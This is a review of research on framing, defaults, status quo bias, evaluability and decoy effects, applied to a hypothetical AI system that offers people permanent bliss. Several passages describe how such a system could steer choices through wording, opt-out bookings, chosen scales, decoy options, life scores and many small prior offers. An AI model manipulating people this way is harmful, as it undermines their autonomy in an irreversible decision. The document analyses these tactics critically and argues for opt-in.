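One experiment tested whether speakers choose their words like this. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so that some landed on the rarer colour most of the time. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people with a mostly white die described the result by how often black came up, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended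 to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

Listeners seem to notice this. People were more likely to hand over a cup that had started full when the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup" than when they asked for "a half-full cup". A patient who hears about deaths may likewise conclude that the treatment kills more people than most treatments do. Speakers' choice of description also reveals their overall opinion. People who described an outstanding research team were more likely to give its success rate than people who described a hopeless team with the same rate. Sher and McKenzie therefore see a positive description as a kind of implicit recommendation.

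*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether such inferences produce framing effects. In the first experiment, 597 people read a report that girls do as well as boys at maths, or that boys do as well as girls. The first wording implies that boys set the standard. People who were better at spotting such implications in a separate test were more likely to judge that the group used as the standard was naturally better at maths. The effect was smaller among people who named the comparison as an influence on their judgement, which suggests that some of them noticed the implication and rejected it. This difference disappeared in a second experiment, which used groups about which there was no stereotype to reject.

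Information leakage explains why positive wording makes a treatment or a research team more attractive, but it doesn't establish whether people respond by the right amount. It also doesn't easily explain the physicians' responses in the lung cancer study. An experienced physician should learn much less from the wording than a patient who has no idea how dangerous lung surgery usually is, yet the physicians responded at least as strongly as the patients. Some of the physicians may have known little about lung surgery.

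It is also uncertain whether leakage explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The description of the sure programme therefore did reveal a preference, but people tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the original problem uses only one. Sher and McKenzie conclude that there is too little evidence to decide. In *Framing Effects*, they also leave the question open for goal framing, where a message stresses either the benefits of doing something, such as wearing a seat belt, or the drawbacks of not doing it.

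### "Freedom from suffering" or "the end of striving"

An AI system that offers permanent bliss could call it "freedom from suffering" or "the end of striving". Unlike survival and mortality rates, these phrases are not equivalent, because someone could stop suffering and still strive for things. Kühberger distinguishes equivalent descriptions from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different aspects of the same thing, as when a politician calls aid to the poor either a humanitarian act or a government expense. If bliss would end both suffering and striving, each phrase is true but omits something important. A person who accepts the offer under one name and refuses it under the other may just be responding to the only reason she was given each time.

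The system could mention both facts and still influence her through its choice of reference point. Suppose she cares equally about escaping suffering and about continuing to strive. If the system starts from her present life, accepting means gaining relief and losing her striving. The loss weighs more with her than the gain, so she refuses. If it describes bliss as the normal condition, refusing means losing that relief and gaining the chance to strive, so the loss counts in favour of accepting. This applies prospect theory well beyond its evidence, which comes mostly from choices about money and lives. Tversky and Kahneman warn that the theory's usual curve may not apply to ruinous losses.

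According to the leakage account, she would also ask herself why the system used those words. If it is well informed about bliss and calls it "freedom from suffering", she may conclude that the suffering matters most and that the loss of striving is minor. That would be a sensible conclusion if the adviser were knowledgeable, and people can read a default as a recommendation in the same way. The more she trusts the system, the more its wording works as advice, even if it never recommends anything. But if the developers picked the phrase because more people said yes to it, the wording is no evidence about whether bliss would be good for her.

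Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people that a coin toss had decided the wording. The wording then couldn't reveal anyone's opinion, so any remaining effect would need another explanation. In the Whitman experiment, an arbitrary digit decided which question each person was asked, and the answers still differed widely.

Another possible remedy is to show people both descriptions. In the study that I.M. Matters describes, people made the most accurate decisions when they saw survival rates, death rates and the relative reduction in deaths together. The two descriptions may not cancel out, however. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures, while those who saw only mortality figures were less inclined to choose it. *Communicating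 treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of research on presenting such choices, includes an experiment with a similar result, in which a more toxic but more effective treatment lost appeal only when people read a purely negative description. Someone who reads both phrases for bliss might therefore decide much as she would after reading "freedom from suffering" alone.

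## Defaults in electricity plans and organ donation

Even if an AI system described an offer of bliss in balanced terms, it would still have to set a default for people who read the offer and do nothing. Many people keep what they already have or what someone else has preset for them.

### Two groups of electricity customers

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how much Californian households valued a reliable electricity supply. Some of the households had far fewer power cuts than others. Each household chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was its current plan, and knew that the answers would help determine company policy. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, report these first choices:

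| Current service | Preferred their own plan | Preferred the other group's plan |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7%, with rates 30% lower |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8%, with rates 30% higher |

Each plan was about ten times as popular with the people who already had it. This looks like status quo bias, a tendency to favour the current state more than its merits justify. However, the households were not randomly assigned to their plans. The two groups had similar incomes and electricity use, but people with frequent power cuts may have learned to live with them.

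Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving 486 students imaginary decisions. Some students read that they had inherited a large sum and had to choose an investment. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. In a question about college jobs, 74% of students chose a post on the East Coast over one on the West Coast when neither was their current job, but only 21% did when they already had the West Coast job.

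Those percentages come from groups of 31 and 38 students, but the researchers also pooled all the questions. If a share *N* of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then approximately:

- 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo
- 0.83*N* choose it when something else is

It is as if 17% of people keep the status quo, whatever it is, and everyone else chooses as usual. If 10% of people would otherwise choose an option, about 25% choose it when it is the status quo. If 90% would otherwise choose it, the share rises only to about 92%. Being the status quo therefore makes the most difference to options that few people would otherwise choose.

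In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 627 American online workers. They found the bias in decisions about a safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest that changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer and can't turn out badly, whereas a new job may mean moving house and disliking one's colleagues. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be sensible caution about the unknown, and people would have much more reason to be cautious about permanent bliss than about a new job.

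### Organ donors who did nothing

A default can also favour an option that people have never chosen or experienced. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment, first published in 2003, in which 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. They were non-donors by default in the opt-in version and organ donors by default in the opt-out version, and could change their status in either. The third version had no default, so they had to choose.

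When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed to be organ donors. An opt-out default raised this only slightly, to 82%, but an opt-in default cut it nearly in half, to 42%, even though changing status took one mouse click.

The differences between European countries were even larger. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% were registered as donors, while in neighbouring Austria, where they had to opt out, 99.98% counted as donors. In the Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, the authorities sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but this did not change the rate.

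The Austrian figure includes everyone who had never thought about donation, so it doesn't mean that almost all Austrians wanted to be donors. Actual donations differ much less between opt-out and opt-in countries. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, an increase of about 16%. Another team, using a broader set of countries, put the increase at 56%. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many.

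Defaults also matter when people have money at stake. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. New Jersey made the limited right the default and 79% of drivers kept it, while Pennsylvania made the full right the default and 70% kept it. An American firm used to leave new employees out of its pension plan unless they joined. When it began enrolling them automatically at 3% of their pay, the share who saved anything rose from 31% to 86%. But fewer employees chose to save more than 3%, so the default also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

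### The dispute over nudges

A default is a kind of nudge, which changes how choices are presented but leaves every option available. In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a similar estimate of 0.58, but this is based on only 14 effects and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

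The evidence for nudges in general is more controversial. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications, on nudges ranging from defaults to cafeteria portion sizes, and found an average effect size of 0.43. But researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments, which can inflate the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and also got an average close to zero.

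Many nudges could have real effects even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both corrections assume that nudges' true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models imply that researchers left a large number of negative results unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges had a tiny positive effect and a few had a large one. Even under the models' assumptions, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

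Defaults may be among the nudges with large effects, and Szaszi and colleagues exempt them from their scepticism. Laurens van Gestel, in a peer review published with Chambers (2023), *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, writes that Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias in research on defaults and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported. But the effects may be smaller outside academic research. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that nudges of all kinds had an average impact of 8.7% in academic studies but 1.4% in trials by specialised "nudge units", many of which work for governments.

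### Effort, advice and loss

Effort is one of three reasons Johnson and Goldstein suggest for why people stay with a default. Changing a registration may require a form and a stamp, and deciding what should happen to one's body is unpleasant even when it takes a single click. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, much as patients may infer a doctor's opinion from the way she describes a treatment. Telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to protect them. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that their susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed.

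The remaining explanation is that people measure losses from the default. Suppose someone puts a value of 10 on the satisfaction of being a donor and 8 on not having to imagine her body no longer intact. If she starts off the register and losses count double, joining means gaining 10 and losing 16, so she stays off. If she starts on the register, the same values mean that leaving gains her 8 and loses her 20, so she stays on.

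An experiment with coffee mugs supports this explanation. Kahneman and colleagues gave mugs to some students and asked what they would sell them for. Other students, called choosers, had no mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical chooser only $3.12. In a related study, students given a pen were more than twice as likely as others to choose it over chocolate but didn't rate it as any more attractive, so owning the pen seems to have just made it harder to give up.

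### Reasons that crowd out other reasons

Double weight for losses describes the gap between owners and choosers without explaining how it arises in someone's mind. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, proposed an explanation based on memory, which they called query theory. It goes like this:

1. A person who has to value something asks herself a series of questions, or queries, such as "Why would I keep the mug?" and "Why would I rather have the money?"
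2. She asks them one at a time, usually starting with the case for what she has. Owners begin with the merits of the mug, and choosers with the merits of the money.
3. The reasons she finds first make it harder to recall reasons on the other side, just as naming some items on a list can make the rest harder to remember.
4. She decides by weighing the reasons she has found, and there are more of them for the option she considered first.

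When there is a default, a person's first query is about the merits of keeping it. The reasons she recalls then make it harder to recall reasons for switching. She may feel, correctly, that she has considered both sides, but she remembered less of the case for switching.

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had owners and choosers write down their reasons, and found that the two groups' reasons differed in content and order in ways that predicted their prices. When the researchers made owners begin with reasons for giving up the mug, and choosers with reasons for wanting it, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order could also create a similar gap among people who owned nothing. These results are hard to explain if losses simply count double, because a loss would then weigh the same whether someone thought of it first or second.

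More recent evidence comes from town planning. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, Andersson, Timmons and colleagues (2025) asked 800 adults to rate a street layout that favours walking and cycling on a seven-point scale. Some read that the layout already existed and others that it was planned. The average rating was 5.47 among those told it existed and 4.68 among those told it was planned. Less than 10% of the first group disliked the layout, compared with almost 25% of the second. A questionnaire about people's general aversion to losses did not explain the gap.

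Andersson and colleagues think query theory explains the gap, partly because of what people wanted to find out next. Of those who read about the plan, 19% asked about its effects on health, a likely benefit, compared with 29% of those who read about the existing layout. But those who read about the plan also asked less often about effects on services such as ambulances, a likely drawback. Only the description of the plan mentioned the parking spaces drivers would lose, which may account for some of the gap. In two later experiments, presenting the plan as a way to restore benefits the town once had closed about a quarter of the gap.

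An AI system could do the same by presenting bliss as the return of a contentment that the person knew as a child.

### Booked in for Friday

Under opt-in, a person receives bliss only if she asks for it. According to query theory, she will think first of what is good about her present life, such as her daughter and her friends, and then come up with fewer reasons to choose bliss. Under opt-out, the system has already booked the procedure for Friday. She may then think first of what bliss would bring, such as an end to her back pain, and find it harder to come up with what she would miss.

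A default may not affect a woman who is booked in for bliss on Friday as it affects organ donors, because a default and a status quo are different things. Being registered as a donor changes nothing that she can feel, so it easily becomes her normal state. If she is booked in for bliss, she still wakes up in her present life every morning until Friday. The default then favours bliss while the status quo favours refusing it, and we can't tell from the donor experiment which would influence her more. Yam and Feldman designed an experiment that varies the two separately, and Chambers reviewed their plans in 2023, but the experiment only covers choices about light bulbs.

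The default also applies to everyone who never answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 300 would say yes, 300 would say no and 400 would not answer. Even if the default changes nobody's mind, 300 people get bliss under opt-in and 700 under opt-out.

A forced choice avoids counting silence as an answer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, recommended it for organ donation and, according to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, speculated that it might recruit as many donors as presumed consent. But when Virginia required people to choose, about 24% gave no preference. Pressing people for an answer about bliss might only make them construct one on the spot. The system would also still decide whether to ask first about the reasons for accepting or for refusing.

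### When nobody can leave later

People who defend defaults usually point out that anyone who dislikes the preset option can leave it. This defence is reasonable for a pension. If a fifth of the wrongly enrolled employees still in the plan noticed and left each year, only about 11% would remain after ten years, and those who left would have lost little. Even an organ donor has a lifetime to change her mind before anyone acts on her registration.

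If the bliss is permanent, she can object only before the procedure. The system could give her a year's notice instead of a few days, but defaults work because people let such periods pass without acting. Afterwards she could not leave and would not want to, so she would never complain, even if the default had been wrong for her. The system could therefore enrol thousands of people by mistake and find them all satisfied.

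Johnson and Goldstein treat the choice of default as a balance between two mistakes it can cause, missing a willing donor and registering an unwilling one. For bliss, only the first kind of mistake can be corrected. Someone who would have wanted bliss but never asked for it can still ask later, but someone who received it because she didn't object can no longer refuse it.

This is a strong argument for opt-in, and for treating "I don't know" as a refusal for now, but it doesn't make opt-in neutral. If people responded to bliss as they did to organ donation, many who would accept it if they had to choose would never get round to asking for it. For someone in constant pain, even a year's delay would be a serious loss.

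## Options judged alone or side by side

Even if people receive bliss only when they ask for it, the AI system still has to decide whether to describe it on its own or next to other options. Psychologists call these separate evaluation and joint evaluation. People sometimes rank the same two things in opposite orders depending on whether they see them separately or together.

### Two dictionaries, one with a torn cover

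Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Some students saw two dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each. Others saw only one of them.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
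| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

The difference between the prices students gave when they saw only one dictionary could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant. All the students named prices, so this reversal differs from the one Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles, which was between choosing and pricing.

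Hsee's explanation is that few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, while everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. An attribute's evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether its value is good or bad without comparing it with another option. Someone may understand a figure and still find it hard to evaluate, like a traveller who knows that a hotel room costs $50 but doesn't know what rooms usually cost in that country.

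Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, showed how much a scale matters by having 294 students rate a university applicant called Jane. She had taken an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw only one score. These are the average ratings of her potential, from 0 to 10:

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
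|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without a scale, the best possible score earned Jane hardly more than the worst. Students who knew the average distinguished only between scores above and below it, while those who knew the range distinguished between all four scores. Hsee and colleagues think this also explains the results of a well-known survey about birds dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different people were asked about each number of birds, and on average they would pay $80 to save 2,000, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

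If the reversal happens because people lack a scale, giving them one should remove it. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). When he told other students the usual range of distortion, they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player or both.

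People can pay more for a plainly worse option when they judge it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people valued seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup more than eight ounces in a large cup that wasn't full, but only when each person saw just one of the servings. A later replication of the paper's experiments was mostly successful.

The evidence for a complete reversal is less consistent. In another of Hsee's experiments, students set salaries for two programmers, one with more experience and the other with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered more for good grades, while those who saw both offered slightly more for experience. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated this with 896 Americans and salaries adjusted for inflation. People who saw only one candidate offered about $10,000 more for better grades, while those who saw both offered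 only about $1,000 more, a gap indistinguishable from zero. Seeing both candidates made experience matter more, but not enough to reverse the preference.

### Judging a pleasure from its description

In 2010 Hsee and Jiao Zhang expanded this explanation into a general evaluability theory, which identifies three things that help people judge a quantity, any one of which can be enough. The first is comparison with another option, as with the dictionaries. The second is knowledge, such as a jeweller's sense of what counts as a large diamond. The third is innate sensitivity, such as the sense of temperature that lets people find a freezing room unpleasant without having to learn that it is.

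People are innately sensitive to pleasure while they feel it. Someone who gets into a hot bath after a cold walk can enjoy it without comparing it with another bath. But a person who reads the bliss offer has only a description. Suppose it promises a feeling ten times better than the best day of her life. She remembers that day, but she has never felt anything better and can't easily say how ten times better would differ from five or fifty. She can compare bliss with another option only if the system shows her one or she thinks of one herself.

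She may therefore respond to the number much as people responded to the number of birds. This is conjecture, but *When Is More Better?* offers further support, since it shows that people become less sensitive to quantity when they judge by feeling rather than calculation, and imagining bliss surely involves feeling. The system could test this by promising some people five times their best day and others fifty times. If both groups accepted equally often, the number probably had little influence.

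The permanence of bliss should be much easier to judge on its own. Hsee and colleagues point out that people can usually evaluate a feature by itself when it has only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken. Someone reading an offer of permanent bliss doesn't need a second offer to understand that she could never stop the bliss.

### A gamble that nobody should choose

Adding a third option can change people's choices even if hardly anyone picks it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described what is now called the decoy effect, or attraction effect. They added an option that was clearly worse than one of two others, and more people then chose the one it resembled. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, produced the effect with these gambles:

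| | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 73% | $197 | $144 |
| Risky gamble | 28% | $516 | $144 |
| Decoy | 23% | $507 | $117 |

The decoy offers a smaller chance of a smaller prize than the risky gamble, so there is no reason to choose it. Yet 28% of people chose the risky gamble when the decoy was present, compared with 14% when it wasn't. Under the standard theory, adding an option can't make more people choose the risky gamble, because anyone who prefers the safe gamble can still choose it.

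One explanation is that the decoy makes the option it resembles look like a bargain. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and a second gets 35 and costs $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. If the decoy is a third car that gets 36 and costs $42,000, the next mile per gallon costs $7,000, which makes the second car's price seem reasonable.

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the effect, like this calculation, requires numbers. They showed other people the same gambles but drew each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel. The share of people choosing the risky gamble barely changed, from 24% without the decoy to 26% with it. A second experiment with different prizes gave similar results. In a third, some people estimated the chances as percentages before choosing, but the decoy had no effect on them either.

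Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or compared other options that weren't described entirely in numbers. None showed a decoy effect. The only clear change was in the opposite direction. Adding a water with an unappealing name reduced the share choosing the spring water it resembled from 70% to 52%. The researchers also couldn't reproduce any of the five earlier studies they knew of that had found the effect with more realistic options. Yang and Lynn raised similar doubts the same year.

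Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse and don't already have a strong preference. According to an article by Louise Lee (2014), Itamar Simonson, who had also studied the effect, thinks it still applies, with some caveats. Some of the failures may have happened because people didn't notice that the decoy was worse. In the hotel study, for example, 13% of people chose the decoy, a room with plainer decor at the same price. But hardly anyone chose the decoy gamble, with or without the wheel, so most people probably recognised that it was worse. Later research fits a narrower version of the effect. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, decoys often work when people see numbers, usually work less well with pictures, and sometimes drive people towards the competing option.

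### Three ways to present bliss

If the system offers bliss with no other option to compare it to, a person will probably judge it mainly by the features she can evaluate on their own, such as the fact that she can't stop it. The experiments support this prediction for unfamiliar quantities in general, but none of them involved extreme pleasure.

The system could instead show bliss beside a milder improvement in mood that she can end whenever she likes. Bliss then resembles the larger dictionary, because it has an obvious defect but offers more of something that is hard to judge. People shown only the milder offer may be keener on it than people shown only bliss are on bliss. People who see both can tell that bliss is far more intense, and some may come to prefer it.

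*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) gives this prediction some indirect support. Participants rated how ethical it would be to fund imaginary cancer programmes that either saved more patients or spared them more suffering. They rated the two kinds about equally when they saw programmes one at a time, but favoured saving more patients when they saw them in pairs. If intensity works like survival, comparing options should make it count for more. However, participants were judging treatments for others, and the researchers excluded about half of them for failing a comprehension check.

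Seeing the milder offer could also make bliss less attractive. The milder offer lets a person feel better without losing the chance to change her mind, and she could still ask for bliss later. Choosing it for that reason would be a sensible response to a new option rather than a bias.

A system designed to get more people to accept could add a decoy, such as an equally permanent version of bliss that is less intense and causes headaches. The evidence suggests that this would do little if the system described the options in words, and might even put people off. It would be more likely to work if the system gave each version a wellbeing score and a percentage chance of side effects. But people in the experiments usually chose between two products or gambles that both had figures, whereas the main alternative to bliss is the person's present life, which has no score. An AI system that had followed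 her moods for years could give her life a score, such as 61, and her decision would then look much more like the choices in which decoys succeed. It is conjecture that this would make her more likely to accept.

### Choosing between two and living with one

Showing people alternatives seems to improve their decisions. It stopped them from paying more for less ice cream. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The biggest difference in how they had made them was whether they had considered alternatives. Comparison can correct the mistake of giving an attribute weight because it is easy to evaluate rather than because it matters, which *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes.

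People usually compare options in a shop and then live with only one of them. Hsee and colleagues imagine someone choosing between attractive loudspeakers and ugly ones that sound slightly better. In the shop, she hears the difference and buys the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, so she no longer notices that it is better. She still sees the speakers every day, though, and might have enjoyed the attractive pair more.

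The same could happen with two versions of bliss. A person comparing them might accept a serious drawback to get the more intense one, although she would never have noticed the difference while living with only the other. But people are innately sensitive to pleasure, so she might notice a difference in bliss even if she would miss one between loudspeakers.

The argument works less well for the choice between bliss and her present life. On any particular day, permanent bliss would feel the same as bliss that ended the following year, and once blissful, she might not miss her old ambitions. If she ignored everything she wouldn't notice afterwards, she would ignore some of the strongest reasons to refuse. Hsee and colleagues limit their argument to decisions whose main purpose is to get the best experience, but she is partly deciding whether experience is all that matters.

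Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't show whether either way of judging is reliable. For bliss, comparison at least lets a person see what else she could have, if the alternatives are real and not decoys. The system could also give her a scale, as Hsee did with the CD players, without adding another option.

The choice of scale would still influence her. Hsee and colleagues note that the same difference between two test scores looks larger when the possible scores cover a narrow range. In an experiment they cite, changing the range affected judgements only of unfamiliar things, which would include permanent bliss. The system could make bliss look far better than a mild lift in mood by using a scale that ran only from the mild lift to bliss. If the scale started at the worst pain anyone has ever felt, the two would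 look almost the same.

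## Whether experience makes preferences stable

Few people in these experiments had ever put a price on an unpleasant sound or chosen a treatment for lung cancer, so their answers may be poor evidence of what people want once they have had practice. Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, developed this objection into a theory in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996).

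Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that everyone has coherent preferences but doesn't automatically act on them. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott saw rationality as a process of discovery. Someone facing an unfamiliar task is open to many biases, but with strong enough incentives and enough experience, her choices come to reflect her underlying preferences. A framing effect would then be a sign that someone hasn't yet learned to act on her preferences.

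*Preference Discovery*, a paper that models this kind of learning, describes how one of its authors had never eaten celeriac and expected to dislike it, then tried it and liked it. It would be odd to say that she constructed this preference when somebody asked her about celeriac. If she had never tried it, she could have consistently refused it for the rest of her life, even though she would have liked it.

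### Preferences for things that don't exist yet

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people often construct preferences but also have inherent ones, which make them receptive to some things and not others before anyone asks, and even before the product exists. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* retells his example of a pillow that he tried because of its description and the other options, though these don't fully explain why he likes it. People know about some of their stable preferences, such as a liking for heavy metal or for facing forwards on a train, but are unaware of others. Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when people experience a product, because the wording and the alternatives are then less prominent.

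He also thinks that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, he objects that they often used less realistic methods that made an effect as likely as possible. This is a fair criticism of some experiments. Ariely and his co-authors chose poetry because it is ambiguous, and decoys seem to work best when numbers describe the options.

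*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply by other researchers, objects that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. A person might construct the same preference every time because she always starts from the same values.

If Simonson is right, permanent bliss may already suit some people and not others, even though nobody has tried it. People can find out whether a pillow suits them by sleeping on it for a few nights, but enjoying bliss wouldn't show that it suited them, because everyone would enjoy it, including people whose values gave them good reason to refuse it.

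### Easy choices and hard ones

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position. They think people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop more stable ones with experience, and they wanted to know what kind of experience matters. In their first study, 84 students encountered unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted towards the students' pay. Each student began with 20 rounds of one of these tasks:

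- reading descriptions of the sounds
- reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds
- making easy choices, where one of two sounds was just as loud and long as the other but earned fewer points
- making hard choices, where each sound had an advantage, such as more points for a louder noise

All the students then made 45 choices among ten new sounds, showed how sure they were by moving a marker along a scale, and heard each sound they chose. Finally, they rated the ten sounds by dividing 100 points among them. The researchers counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a sound she later rated below the alternative.

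Students who started with easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and those who started with hard choices were the least confident. Hoeffler and Ariely report that the hard-choice group nevertheless had fewer consistency violations. They conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences, while easy choices can give people a false sense of knowing what they want. The evidence that easy choices raise confidence is stronger than the evidence that they reduce consistency, because the groups' total numbers of violations did not differ significantly.

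Violations became less common with practice. Among students who had started by hearing the sounds, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Some of this drop may only reflect timing, since the last choices came just before the ratings that the researchers compared them with.

In another study, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the set. Their choices conflicted with their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have conflicted about two thirds of the time, so the students were only slightly more consistent than chance at first and improved modestly with practice. They also became quicker and more confident about how much each feature should count.

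Even a single choice may have some effect. Hoeffler and Ariely had half of 182 students choose between two products, such as bicycles, while the other half only read about them. The choosers then gave slightly narrower ranges for the importance of features such as price and weight, but the difference was marginally significant (*p* = 0.055), and the students answered for the average student rather than for themselves.

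### Card traders who learned to swap

Stronger evidence that experience matters comes from sports card traders. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) found that the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it, as the students did with their coffee mugs, weakened as traders' experience increased. But people who feel little attachment to their possessions may trade more, in which case the experience itself didn't weaken the effect.

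To find out, List (2011) gave beginners some experience, in a paper with the same title. At a card show near Chicago, he recruited 60 visitors who normally made no trades at all. Each received one of two pieces of sports memorabilia for filling in a survey and could then swap it for the other. The hour of the visit decided which item a person got, so about half of them should have wanted to swap if ownership made no difference. He then gave half of the visitors about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made over the following months. He repeated the test twice with new items:

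| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10.0% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| Not encouraged | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

By February, the new traders seemed to have lost their attachment to whichever item they received. List warns that the groups were small and that people he had rewarded for trading may have felt they were supposed to trade.

It is less clear what the traders had learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, point out that List had also found a weaker endowment effect for mugs and chocolate bars among experienced card traders. Years of trading cards are unlikely to teach anyone whether they prefer a mug to chocolate. Engelmann and Hollard therefore distinguish uncertainty about which item is better from uncertainty about trading itself, such as a fear of being cheated or of offending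 the other person. Someone who worries about trading learns slowly because she avoids the trades that would reassure her.

Researchers gave 74 students in Martinique everyday goods such as coffee or rice, which they traded with each other for three rounds. Trading was optional in some sessions. In the others, students lost their item unless they exchanged it for the other kind. Afterwards, each student received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper and could swap it in private. Students from the optional sessions still showed the endowment effect, while those who had been under pressure to trade did not.

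Both groups had the same chance to find out what they liked, so students probably learned from the pressure that trading was safe. An AI system could teach something similar by making a person many small, harmless offers before it mentioned bliss. She might become more comfortable saying yes to the system without learning anything about whether she wanted bliss.

### Tasting the beef

Experience can also weaken a framing effect, such as the one with the beef labels. Levin and Gaeth found in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988) that "75% lean" and "25% fat" made less difference to people's ratings once they had tasted the meat.

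Their explanation is that people average what they read with what they taste. Suppose the "lean" label alone would earn a rating of 8, the "fat" label a 4, and the taste alone a 6. If people give the label and the taste equal weight, the ratings become 7 and 5, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2. If taste gets three times as much weight as the label, the gap is only 1. Some gap remains as long as the label has any weight. According to the replies to Simonson, context can also affect how much people enjoy an experience, so the label might change the taste as well.

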